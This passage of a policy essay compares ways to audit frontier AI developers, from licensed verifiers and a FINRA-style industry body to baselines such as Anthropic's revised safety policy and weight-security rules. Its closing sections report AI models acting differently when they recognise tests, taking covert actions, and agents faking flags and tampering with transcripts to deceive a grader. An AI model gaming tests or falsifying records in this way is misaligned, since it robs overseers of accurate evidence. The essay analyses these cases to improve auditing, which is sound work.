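Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this model can fail. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The law shielded the agencies from liability, and the government did not formally oversee them. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which crashed twice after the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work. They conclude that licensed verifiers work only if the government pays for experts to oversee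 them. A legislature that refused to fund an agency of examiners might also refuse to fund that oversight.

One advantage of the scheme over the others is that a verifier can hold licences in several countries. Canada and Japan might both accept a verifier that the United Arab Emirates rejected. Each country would still set its own goals, but a developer could choose a verifier according to where it wanted to sell and would not have to satisfy every country's inspectors separately.

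### Liability protection for developers that opt in

Hadfield and Clark would make every developer hire a verifier. Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted a voluntary version that relies on a reward. A developer that submits to a licensed verifier gains some protection if somebody later sues over harm its models have caused. A California bill, SB 813, took this approach when Thomas described it in April 2026. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", which could grant legal benefits to the companies they verified. (California has since passed laws on AI verifiers.)

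Voluntary schemes are easier to enact, but developers can stay out of them. Thomas objects that SB 813 therefore does nothing about the competition that leads developers to skimp on safety. The legal protection may also attract the wrong companies, since it is worth most to developers that expect to be sued.

If a developer's agent wrecked a hospital's computers, a broad liability shield might leave the hospital with no claim against the developer, even if the verifier had been careless. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the best available precautions could not plausibly have prevented.

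Thomas also discusses private governance, a variant in which developers join one of several certified private bodies. If one member's safety lapse causes the government to decertify the body, every member loses its protection. Developers would therefore have reason to join strict bodies and watch their fellow members. The threat is weaker in a body with two or three members, because there are few others to apply pressure or lose protection. Thomas would require a minimum number of members, but he says this would nearly turn the scheme into a self-regulatory organisation.

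### How FINRA gets its power

A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces binding rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. Most of the AI proposals take as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American securities brokerages. Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

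FINRA's power comes from federal law. A 1938 statute let the SEC authorise private associations to regulate brokers who trade outside the stock exchanges. Hadfield notes that the law allowed for more than one such association, but FINRA now has a monopoly. A brokerage must belong to it to trade securities with the public, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. Industry fees cover FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion, which is nearly as large as the SEC's.

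FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC reviews them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the public has 60 days to comment while the SEC decides whether to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often take a few months. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules, although it seldom rewrites them.

FINRA then enforces the rules, including one that requires brokerages to supervise their staff. If a broker sold unsuitable bonds to pensioners and nobody at the firm had reviewed his trades, FINRA could punish the firm for poor supervision, and the SEC could pursue any breach of the securities laws. FINRA's penalties range from fines to a permanent bar. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

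In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* reports that FINRA then changed its rules, and that in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. The first developer that a FINRA for AI tried to shut down could afford better lawyers than Alpine, and would bring the same kind of lawsuit.

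### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google proposed a similar body in June, which it called a FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in an essay for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He told the news site Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. That timetable was ambitious, because the body would need an act of Congress to make its rules binding.

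Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal (2026), citing unnamed sources. Technology leaders had complained about June's improvised restrictions on new models. In late July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

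It is unclear what has happened to the plan since. September's White House accord is no substitute because it is voluntary, whereas FINRA depends on compulsory membership.

Most of these proposals leave out the details that would decide whether the body worked. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, tries to supply them. Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models reach. The government supervisor would adjust this threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. The body's examiners would audit developers from the selection of training data to the monitoring of finished models. Models that a company kept for its own use would also have to pass safety tests.

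Thomas changed his mind on some points between April and July. He first suggested giving each member company a seat on the board, but now prefers to have the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, so that no one firm can easily push through rules that favour it. Independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. He also wanted AI developers to pay fees to the body, but now proposes a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. Each developer would then have less financial influence over the body.

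Thomas prefers to build the supervisor on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. He would not give the job to the SEC, as the Treasury plan reportedly does, because the SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organisation but cannot judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The supervisor could ask the industry body for a rule by a set date and impose its own if the response was inadequate. It could also punish developers directly, or punish the body for failing to do so.

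Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model to American customers only if the body had certified it. The supervisor would handle models that anyone can download and keep a register of those it had cleared. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get hold of an uncertified model, but he expects the rules to catch most business use.

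### Speed and expertise

Contracted auditors can start soonest. Anthropic announced its embedded team from Accenture within days of promising to accept one, whereas licensed verifiers and an industry body would both need legislation, a board and staff. Once they existed, licensed verifiers might adapt fastest. A verifier that found a flaw in its tests could change them the same day, if its methods still satisfied the government. FINRA's procedure for changing minor rules is nearly as quick. An auditing profession could be slower because traditional standards take years to revise. Brundage and colleagues would therefore set broad goals in the standards and let auditors change their methods.

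Hadfield mentions a complaint that FINRA has become "governmentalized" and so has lost the advantages of being private. An AI body might change in the same way after a few lawsuits and congressional hearings.

None of these institutions would create more experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, and METR has between 21 and 50 staff. Private bodies could at least pay well. Thomas suggests roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, which no government agency could match. He argues that Congress never gives direct regulators the same freedom over pay and funding as self-regulatory organisations. This is slightly overstated, since the OCC, which collects fees from banks, can already pay more than ordinary civil-service salaries, though not $1 million.

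An industry body could also borrow experts from its members, who would know the newest techniques. But an engineer who spends six months writing safety rules and then returns to OpenAI may be reluctant to write one that OpenAI would strongly oppose. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors instead. Many graduate students have the technical skills, and most would benefit from the extra income.

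### Legal authority

A contract auditor can see only what the contract allows, and a developer that dislikes the auditor's questions can decline to renew the contract. A licensed verifier would be stronger because the law would require the developer to hire one, although the developer could still choose which. An industry body on the FINRA model would have the most power of the three, and a developer could not shop for a more lenient one.

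Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American constitutional law, Congress can let a private organisation make binding rules only if a government agency supervises it. Thomas would therefore require the supervisor to approve every rule and would also let the supervisor enforce the rules itself. Licensed verifiers could conflict with the doctrine if they wrote requirements and collected fines with only occasional government review. Auditors working under voluntary contracts would avoid this problem.

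Thomas sees one legal advantage in an industry body set up as a private nonprofit, which is that the president could not dismiss its board. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new AI agency would be subject to political control whatever its statute said. The nonprofit's board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This protection is worth having, but it is incomplete because the president would control the supervisor that approves the body's rules and budget.

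### Antitrust risk and rules written by incumbents

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models for three months, the agreement would look much like a cartel, even if they meant to improve safety. An industry body is designed to have these companies coordinate, so it needs an exemption. FINRA's statute allows rival brokerages to coordinate on standards, and Thomas wants Congress to allow AI companies to do the same. In the meantime, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which can exempt a voluntary agreement between companies from antitrust liability.

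Auditors and verifiers raise fewer antitrust problems because developers don't have to talk to one another. But the verifiers might collude, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, or one of them might take over the market.

An exemption that makes coordination legal doesn't ensure that firms coordinate honestly. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more when it might have been an eighth, which cost a customer an extra $125 on a thousand shares. The dealers were members of FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police them. The SEC later required more public representatives on its governing board. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry's governors need two more votes for a majority.

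Thomas is not very worried that established AI developers would write rules to keep out newcomers. He argues that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would make little difference. But rules can also exclude rivals in other ways, and might require a safety technique that only the established developers know how to use, or a testing period that the largest company can survive more easily than a start-up with six months of cash. Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, who could agree more easily than FINRA's thousands of members with conflicting interests. The Washington Examiner's article supports a FINRA for AI but also warns of a cartel, and would require Congress to vote again after five years.

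Developers could influence the other arrangements less directly, by pressing auditors to accept existing practice as the standard or by choosing the verifier with the least demanding requirements. Thomas objects that SB 813 wastes developers' knowledge by giving them no direct role in setting standards. Keeping incumbents out of the drafting does lose some of that knowledge, but a supervisor could recover part of it by questioning their staff.

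### Choosing and combining

The table assumes that each model works roughly as its advocates intend.

| | Government supervisor | Independent auditors | Licensed verifiers | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Congress in broad terms, then the agency | An oversight body, with government approval | Government sets the result; verifiers write the detail | The industry body, with government approval |
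| Who appoints and pays the auditor | The agency hires examiners; industry fees could pay them | Usually the developer; possibly a levy | The developer, from a licensed list | The industry body, from a levy or fees |
| Who can punish a developer | The agency | Nobody, unless a law or contract adds a penalty | The verifier, if authorised, and the government | The industry body and its supervisor |
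| What happens if the auditor fails | Congress can investigate, and the president can replace the leaders | The auditor can lose its accreditation or pay a fine | The verifier can lose its licence | The supervisor can overrule or sanction the body |
| Speed | Quick to ask questions; slower to make rules | Quick to start; standards may lag | Slow to start; quick to change methods | Slow to start; fairly quick to change rules |
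| Expertise | Limits on pay make hiring hard | Good pay, but a small pool | Good pay and outside investment, but a small pool | Good pay and staff on loan from members |
| Legal authority | Strongest | Weakest without a statute | Strong with a statute, but open to challenge | Strong if an agency truly reviews its decisions |
| Antitrust risk | Low | Low | Moderate, if verifiers collude | High without an exemption |
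| Risk that incumbents write the rules | Moderate, through lobbying | Moderate, through custom and fees | Moderate, through choice of verifier | High |

A government could combine several of these models. Private auditors could do the technical work for a government supervisor, which would read their reports, repeat some of their tests and order the developer to fix the problems they found. An industry body could also hire outside auditors. Thomas suggests that the industry body could prescribe the process they must follow, since a process is easier to check than a result. Any scheme with private auditors would benefit from a PCAOB-style body to inspect them, which could also license Hadfield and Clark's verifiers.

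An industry body and a government supervisor can also share enforcement, as FINRA and the SEC do. Thomas expects the industry body to handle routine examinations and lighter penalties while the supervisor saves its resources for serious violations. This makes sense for 3,000 brokerages, but half a dozen AI developers may not need two sets of examiners. A supervisor that already had capable examiners would gain little from the industry body except help with technical rules.

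Other features fit together badly. If a single industry body wrote the rules for everyone, verifiers could compete to carry out its audits but not to devise better requirements. A liability shield also loses most of its purpose once the law makes audits compulsory, because developers would have to accept audits even without that incentive.

The models can also be adopted in sequence. Developers can hire auditors now, and the government could refuse to buy AI services from companies that do not, which Brundage and colleagues recommend particularly for health and defence. Congress could later give a supervisor the power to choose the auditors and act on their findings. The supervisor would still need to examine some things itself. If it read only the auditor's summary, and the auditor had relied on logs that the developer selected, oversight would again depend on trusting the developer.

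## Setting the conduct that audits check against

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. An auditor with full access could confirm the number, inspect a sample of the repairs and record how long each one took. She could not say whether Anthropic had done anything wrong, because so many flaws might result from years of carelessness or from an unusually thorough search. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers the number typical of what AI tools are uncovering across the industry.

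An auditor needs a baseline of conduct, the minimum that every developer must do, before she can find that a developer has fallen short. If the law gave developers 30 days to fix a serious flaw, for example, she could call a 45-day repair a breach.

Officials need a baseline too. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A developer cannot prepare for such a decision, and an auditor cannot check in advance whether a model would pass. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that a proposed federal framework for testing models before release could not be enforced until its terms were defined.

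A government could use each developer's own safety policy as the baseline, impose a general duty such as avoiding unreasonable risk, write detailed technical rules, or set targets for outcomes.

### The developer's own safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A regulator could require each developer to obey its own policy. This would be quick, because legislators would not need to understand the technology, and a developer could hardly complain that its own promises were unreasonable. An auditor could clearly determine whether the company had kept its word. But a developer could pass every audit by promising very little, or by changing a promise that had become inconvenient.

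Anthropic's policy originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards are not ready.

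On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped this pledge. Before then, an auditor could have reported a breach if she found that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards and that training had continued. Anthropic might have cited an escape clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new version the same facts would not be a breach. The new version also moved protection against theft by hackers working for a state from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

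Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some duties that an auditor can check. For example, it must publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. An auditor could find it in breach for publishing a report late, but not for going ahead after a report concluded that the risk was unacceptably high, as long as the company followed its own approval procedure.

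Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Anthropic also said that government had been slow to act and that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

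Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies might take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, it thought the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the next safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says it rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. They would also have forced auditors to report full compliance with a meaningless standard.

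Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also prefers an open reversal to a silent one, but objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been free to revise the policy, though he admits that readers could easily have thought it was binding. One commenter on the post insists that the old text read as unconditional. Whoever is right, the policy is a poor legal baseline because its readers cannot agree on whether it was binding.

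Smaller edits can matter as much to an auditor. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it activated a stricter security standard for the first time, and it also changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the weights. On 10 February 2026 it said that its latest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

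Each of these changes may have had a good reason, and Anthropic published every version. But an auditor who checked the company only against its current policy would have missed all of them.

The new safety goals can be demanding. In February Anthropic set out to build a system that could find ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside hackers in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, nearly three months early, based on the company's own comparison. An auditor could usefully repeat the comparison and check how many hackers took part, since a smaller reward would probably attract fewer and make the goal easier to meet.

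Anthropic has since been more cautious than its policy requires. When it postponed training its next model, it said it might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. These are real restraints, but because the policy doesn't require them, an auditor could report no breach of it if Anthropic abandoned them in January.

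A regulator could make company policies more useful by limiting when companies can change them. It might require three months' notice before a developer weakens a commitment, and keep the old version in force for any model already in training. The auditor would then check each decision against the policy that applied when the company made it. These limits would not stop a developer from promising too little in the first place.

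### A general duty

The law could instead require every developer to avoid unreasonable risk, much as it requires banks to be safe and sound. The power to block unsafe models in Amodei's proposed law would depend on a similar judgement. A developer cannot rewrite such a duty, and it goes out of date slowly because a court or regulator can raise the standard of reasonable care as knowledge improves.

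An auditor could conclude, with reasons, that a developer had taken less care than a sensible competitor would have. Her finding would be strongest if the developer had skipped a precaution that all its competitors took. If they had also skipped it, she would have to argue from first principles, and another competent auditor might disagree. The developer could also prepare for the audit by commissioning a long risk assessment and having a committee discuss it, without changing its plans.

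Banks already have a general duty of this kind. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, argues that it lacks an essential part, because Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but never said how safe. Congress cannot have meant perfectly safe, because a bank that took no risk could only buy government bonds, not lend to households or businesses. Someone therefore has to decide how many bank failures the country should tolerate in return for more lending.

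In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, examiners in effect decided how safe banks should be. They probably did not think of it in those terms, but their judgements about particular loans and practices added up to a national policy. The agencies have since written enough regulations to fill half a dozen volumes, including detailed capital requirements. Tarullo thinks these rules now embody that decision.

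He concludes from this that examiners should stop banks from defeating the purpose of a rule while obeying its words, but should not privately demand more safety than the rules were meant to achieve. Where there is no rule, examiners still have to weigh lending against safety themselves, preferably with guidance from senior officials.

An AI examiner would start with hardly any rules, much like a bank examiner in the 1960s. She might have to decide whether earlier access to a model that speeds up medical research justifies a small chance that terrorists will misuse it, which is a decision for elected politicians.

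The missing standard also makes supervisors hard to hold to account. Tarullo points out that critics can blame supervision for almost any bank failure, because nobody has defined what it was supposed to achieve. Banks complain when examiners ask too much, but the public rarely finds out when examiners ask too little, so agency leaders can relax supervision without much notice. In October 2025, two of the three federal banking agencies proposed to define "unsafe or unsound" practices mainly by whether they could materially harm a bank's finances. Tarullo says outsiders cannot tell whether examiners will still check the models banks use to estimate losses.

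Congress could avoid some of these problems in AI without setting an exact level of acceptable risk. It could say which disasters developers must guard against and how capable an attacker they must withstand. It should also say what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, could not show whether the risk was low or high. Those results would count against release if the law made the developer prove that the risk was low, but the model could go on sale if the regulator had to prove that it was high.

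### Detailed technical rules

A technical rule might require a developer to run a named test before release, or to keep certain records for two years. An auditor can usually say whether the developer complied, and two auditors should agree. Developers also know what they have to do to comply.

Rules that prescribe a specific technique go out of date fastest. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to adjust their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If researchers found a safer method, a developer might have to use the old one as well to stay within the law. A rule that named a particular test could become useless as soon as models learned to recognise the test, whereas a rule on keeping records might last for years.

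A developer can also obey the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Tarullo writes that early international rules required banks to hold capital against promises to lend that lasted more than a year, but not against shorter ones. Banks soon made many of these promises last just under a year, which left them with almost the same risk but no capital requirement. A rule that required new safety tests after every major update to an AI model might similarly lead a developer to release ten minor updates instead of one major one.

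A company can comply with a rule and still be close to failure, as Silicon Valley Bank was at the end of 2022. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose that year. The rules allowed a bank of its size to ignore these losses when calculating its capital, unless it sold the bonds. At the end of the year it reported $15 billion of equity (its assets minus its debts). At market prices, its equity was minus $3 billion. An auditor who checked the bank's capital against the rules would have found it well above the minimum, a few months before the bank collapsed.

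### Outcome targets set by government

A government could set the result it wants and let the developer choose the method, as in Hadfield and Clark's plan for licensed verifiers. It might require the chance of anyone stealing a model's weights to stay below 1 per cent a year. The target would hardly go out of date, since the public will always want to prevent theft, and developers could adopt better defences without waiting for a new rule.

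It is hard to tell whether a developer has met the target. An environmental inspector can measure the pollution coming out of a chimney, but a bank supervisor, as Tarullo notes, cannot observe a 1 per cent risk of failure. Bank regulators therefore rely on things they can measure, such as capital. A clean record proves little when disasters are rare. If the true chance of theft at a developer were 10 per cent a year, ten times the target, the developer would still have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without a theft, and an auditor could be certain that something was wrong only after the weights had been stolen.

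The auditor would otherwise have to rely on an estimate, which depends on assumptions the developer may choose. When Silicon Valley Bank's own models produced worrying results, the bank changed their assumptions and carried on with the same business. Its examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. An AI developer could lower its estimated risk of theft just as easily by assuming thieves were less skilled. Such estimates would also go out of date quickly, because hacking tools improve with every new model.

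A target might still work for attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment, if these are common enough to count. But the government has to be careful about what it counts, because a target for finding fewer security flaws would have penalised Anthropic for its 18,000 repairs and encouraged it to stop looking for them.

### Starting with principles and hardening them into rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely and securely, and replacing many of them with detailed rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments would quickly build their own expertise. The researchers would write some requirements as rules from the start, and they do not expect every subject to need the same amount of detail.

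Their case depends on seven assumptions, most of which look sound. The risks are still poorly understood and many safety practices are immature, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests show. Developers know the most about how to improve safety but have commercial reasons to do too little. Developers can also cope with some legal uncertainty, which seems fair to ask of a company like Anthropic, worth about $1.3 trillion in late November.

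Starting with principles relies on the doubtful assumption that regulators with limited expertise and information can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size within a few years and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Its examiners had access to its records but did not appreciate how much danger it was in. Similarly, an examiner who does not know enough to write a rule on securing model weights may not recognise poor security. Regulators that start with principles therefore need good staff more urgently, because they have fewer rules to fall back on.

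Tarullo's argument suggests a further condition, that the principle itself should specify how much risk society should accept. A principle worded only as "safe and secure" leaves that choice to the examiner. Legislators could make the choice in the principle and still leave the methods open.

American banking also moved from principles to rules, but slowly. Until the 1980s the agencies treated minimum capital levels as guidelines, and a bank that fell below them could expect questions from its supervisor. The first binding rule came in 1985, some 120 years after federal examination began. AI regulators could move faster by copying another feature of banking law, which lets the agencies set some standards as either regulations or guidelines. If a bank fails to meet one of these standards, the agency must demand a plan to correct the problem if the standard is a regulation, and may demand one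 if it is a guideline. An AI supervisor could introduce a new safeguard as a guideline, see how it worked at three or four developers for a year, and then decide whether to make it binding.

The rules that audits check against may never be written. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* warns that principles alone rarely make useful legislative text. Congress could set a deadline for rules on subjects already well understood, such as access to model weights and incident reporting. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes that a neutral technical agency write the audit standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society groups. It suggests the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would at least keep the audited companies from writing the standards themselves.

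### An example: securing the model weights

"Secure the model weights" is a sensible principle, but an auditor could not find a breach of it until someone specified which thieves the developer had to stop. If the law required protection against the most capable state hackers, every developer would probably be in breach, given RAND's view that such protection is not yet possible. If the law covered only outsiders, a developer could ignore the risk of theft by its own staff.

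A workable requirement might say that a developer must be able to prevent a well-funded criminal group, including one that has recruited an employee, from copying the weights of a frontier model. It could then set some minimum precautions:

1. No person or AI agent may have permanent permission to copy the weights.
2. Two people other than the requester must approve each permission and record the reason for it, and the permission must expire within 24 hours.
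3. The developer must log every use of the weights, and nobody with access to the weights may be able to alter the log.
4. An outside team must try to steal the weights every six months, and the developer must fix any weakness it exploits within 30 days.

Several of these precautions resemble Anthropic's plans, announced in October 2024, to grant only temporary access to its weights, require other employees' approval and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. They should therefore be practical for a large developer.

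To check compliance, the auditor would take the list of permissions and the log directly from the developer's systems and match each use of the weights to an approval. If the developer granted 212 permissions between April and June, the auditor might pick 60 at random, interview some of the people who approved them, and ask an engineer whose permission had expired to try opening the files. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as a trap for intruders. An auditor could have someone open fake weights without warning the security team, and time the team's response.

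The auditor might then write: "Four of the 60 permissions we sampled exceeded the 24-hour limit, one of them by 19 days. The holder of that permission opened the weights twice after it should have expired. The developer breached the second precaution. We found no evidence that anyone removed the weights from the company." If the sample was typical, about 14 of all 212 permissions lasted too long. One would have been enough for a breach, but the estimate would help a supervisor judge how serious the problem was.

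The same evidence might not establish a breach under a different baseline. If the company had promised only "strict access controls" in its policy, it could dispute whether it had broken that promise. It would also have met a target of no thefts, as far as anyone could tell.

The developer could still evade the second precaution by giving an engineer a new 24-hour permission every morning for a year. This would technically comply, but a corrupt employee would have almost the same opportunity as with permanent access. The examiner could object because the developer must be able to stop the criminal group described at the start of the requirement, and the four precautions are only a minimum.

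The precautions will also need updating. A rule written in 2023 might have mentioned only employees and missed the AI agents that now do much of a developer's work. The supervisor should be able to revise the precautions without waiting for Congress, but Congress should decide how capable a thief developers must guard against, since that determines how much risk the public will bear.

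## Giving auditors access to records, models and staff

The auditor took her sample of 60 permissions to copy a developer's weights straight from the developer's systems, which is how she found four that lasted too long. If the developer had chosen the sample, she might have found none.

Nobody has settled how much access an auditor should have. When Anthropic announced its first embedded team in September, it said there were "as yet, no standards for what information embedded evaluators should have access to" (CNBC, 2026).

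### What each kind of access can answer

The access auditors need depends on the claims they are checking. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluation groups. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to undermine the company's control, that the models do not try to do so in demanding tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Testing the models mainly helps Apollo check the second claim. For the others, it needs training records, logs of the models' internal use and access to the monitoring systems.

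The table gives one question for each kind of material that an auditor might request.

| Material | A question it helps to answer | Why other evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Will the model help a persistent user make a toxin? | A description of the safeguards does not show how they hold up under pressure |
| Model internals | Did the developer pass on the model's real answer to a test question? | A substituted answer can look just as plausible |
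| Training records | Did training reward the model for cheating? | The finished model may cheat without revealing where the habit came from |
| Deployment logs, including internal use | Has the model tried to escape its limits during real work? | It may behave differently in tests |
| Internal test results | Did the developer leave out a test that went badly? | The developer chooses which results to publish |
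| Security records | Who has copied the weights? | The model's behaviour is the same whoever holds a copy |
| Board papers | Did the directors know of a warning when they approved a release? | Their memories may differ, or may improve after an accident |
| Staff interviews | Did a manager press the safety team to sign off early? | People seldom put such pressure in writing |

Companies can slant some of this evidence more easily than the rest. For its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Written answers are quick and often useful, but a company writes them after seeing the questions, so a log recorded automatically months earlier is usually better evidence.

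Anthropic and OpenAI limit auditors' access differently. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those its own risk assessors have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic.

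Anthropic's approach is better for finding problems that nobody suspected, because an auditor cannot request a record if she does not know it exists. OpenAI's approach exposes fewer secrets and may be adequate when the auditor has a narrow claim to check and can ask for more.

### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 of every 100 real tasks. It recognises 80 of every 100 test tasks as tests and follows the rules in all of those. In the other 20 it behaves as usual and breaks the rules twice. The auditor would report a rate of 2 per cent, a fifth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests would make her more confident in that figure without correcting it.

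OpenAI and Apollo tested how often OpenAI's models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The o3 model did so in 13 per cent of cases. After OpenAI trained it to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. The rate for o4-mini, a smaller model, fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. But OpenAI cautions in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. If o3 had recognised 97 per cent of the tests and taken no covert actions in those, but kept its old rate in the rest, it would also have scored about 0.4 per cent (0.03 × 13). The training probably did improve the model's behaviour, but the scores alone cannot show by how much.

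The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knew that they were in a test and worked hard to deceive the grader. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. Many could not do this by the permitted route. The agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria gave estimates of around 50 per cent. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands or results, although all the fakes that METR found were small trials.

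These figures show how agents behaved when they knew they were being graded, so they do not measure how often a model recognizes a disguised test. They still show that an auditor cannot treat the record of a test as neutral evidence either.

The agents made little effort to disguise their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and apparently did not expect the grader to read it. An auditor who saw only their actions could miss a deception that they had openly planned in their reasoning. Developers can give auditors access to chains of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models, with unedited chains of thought, for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access will remain useful only as long as models keep writing their plans down.

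An auditor can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work. If the model asks permission before deleting files in 99 per cent of tests but only 70 per cent of similar real tasks, the auditor has good reason to distrust the tests.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers are reluctant to reveal the inside of a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure when an auditor can make up for this lack of access by asking more questions.

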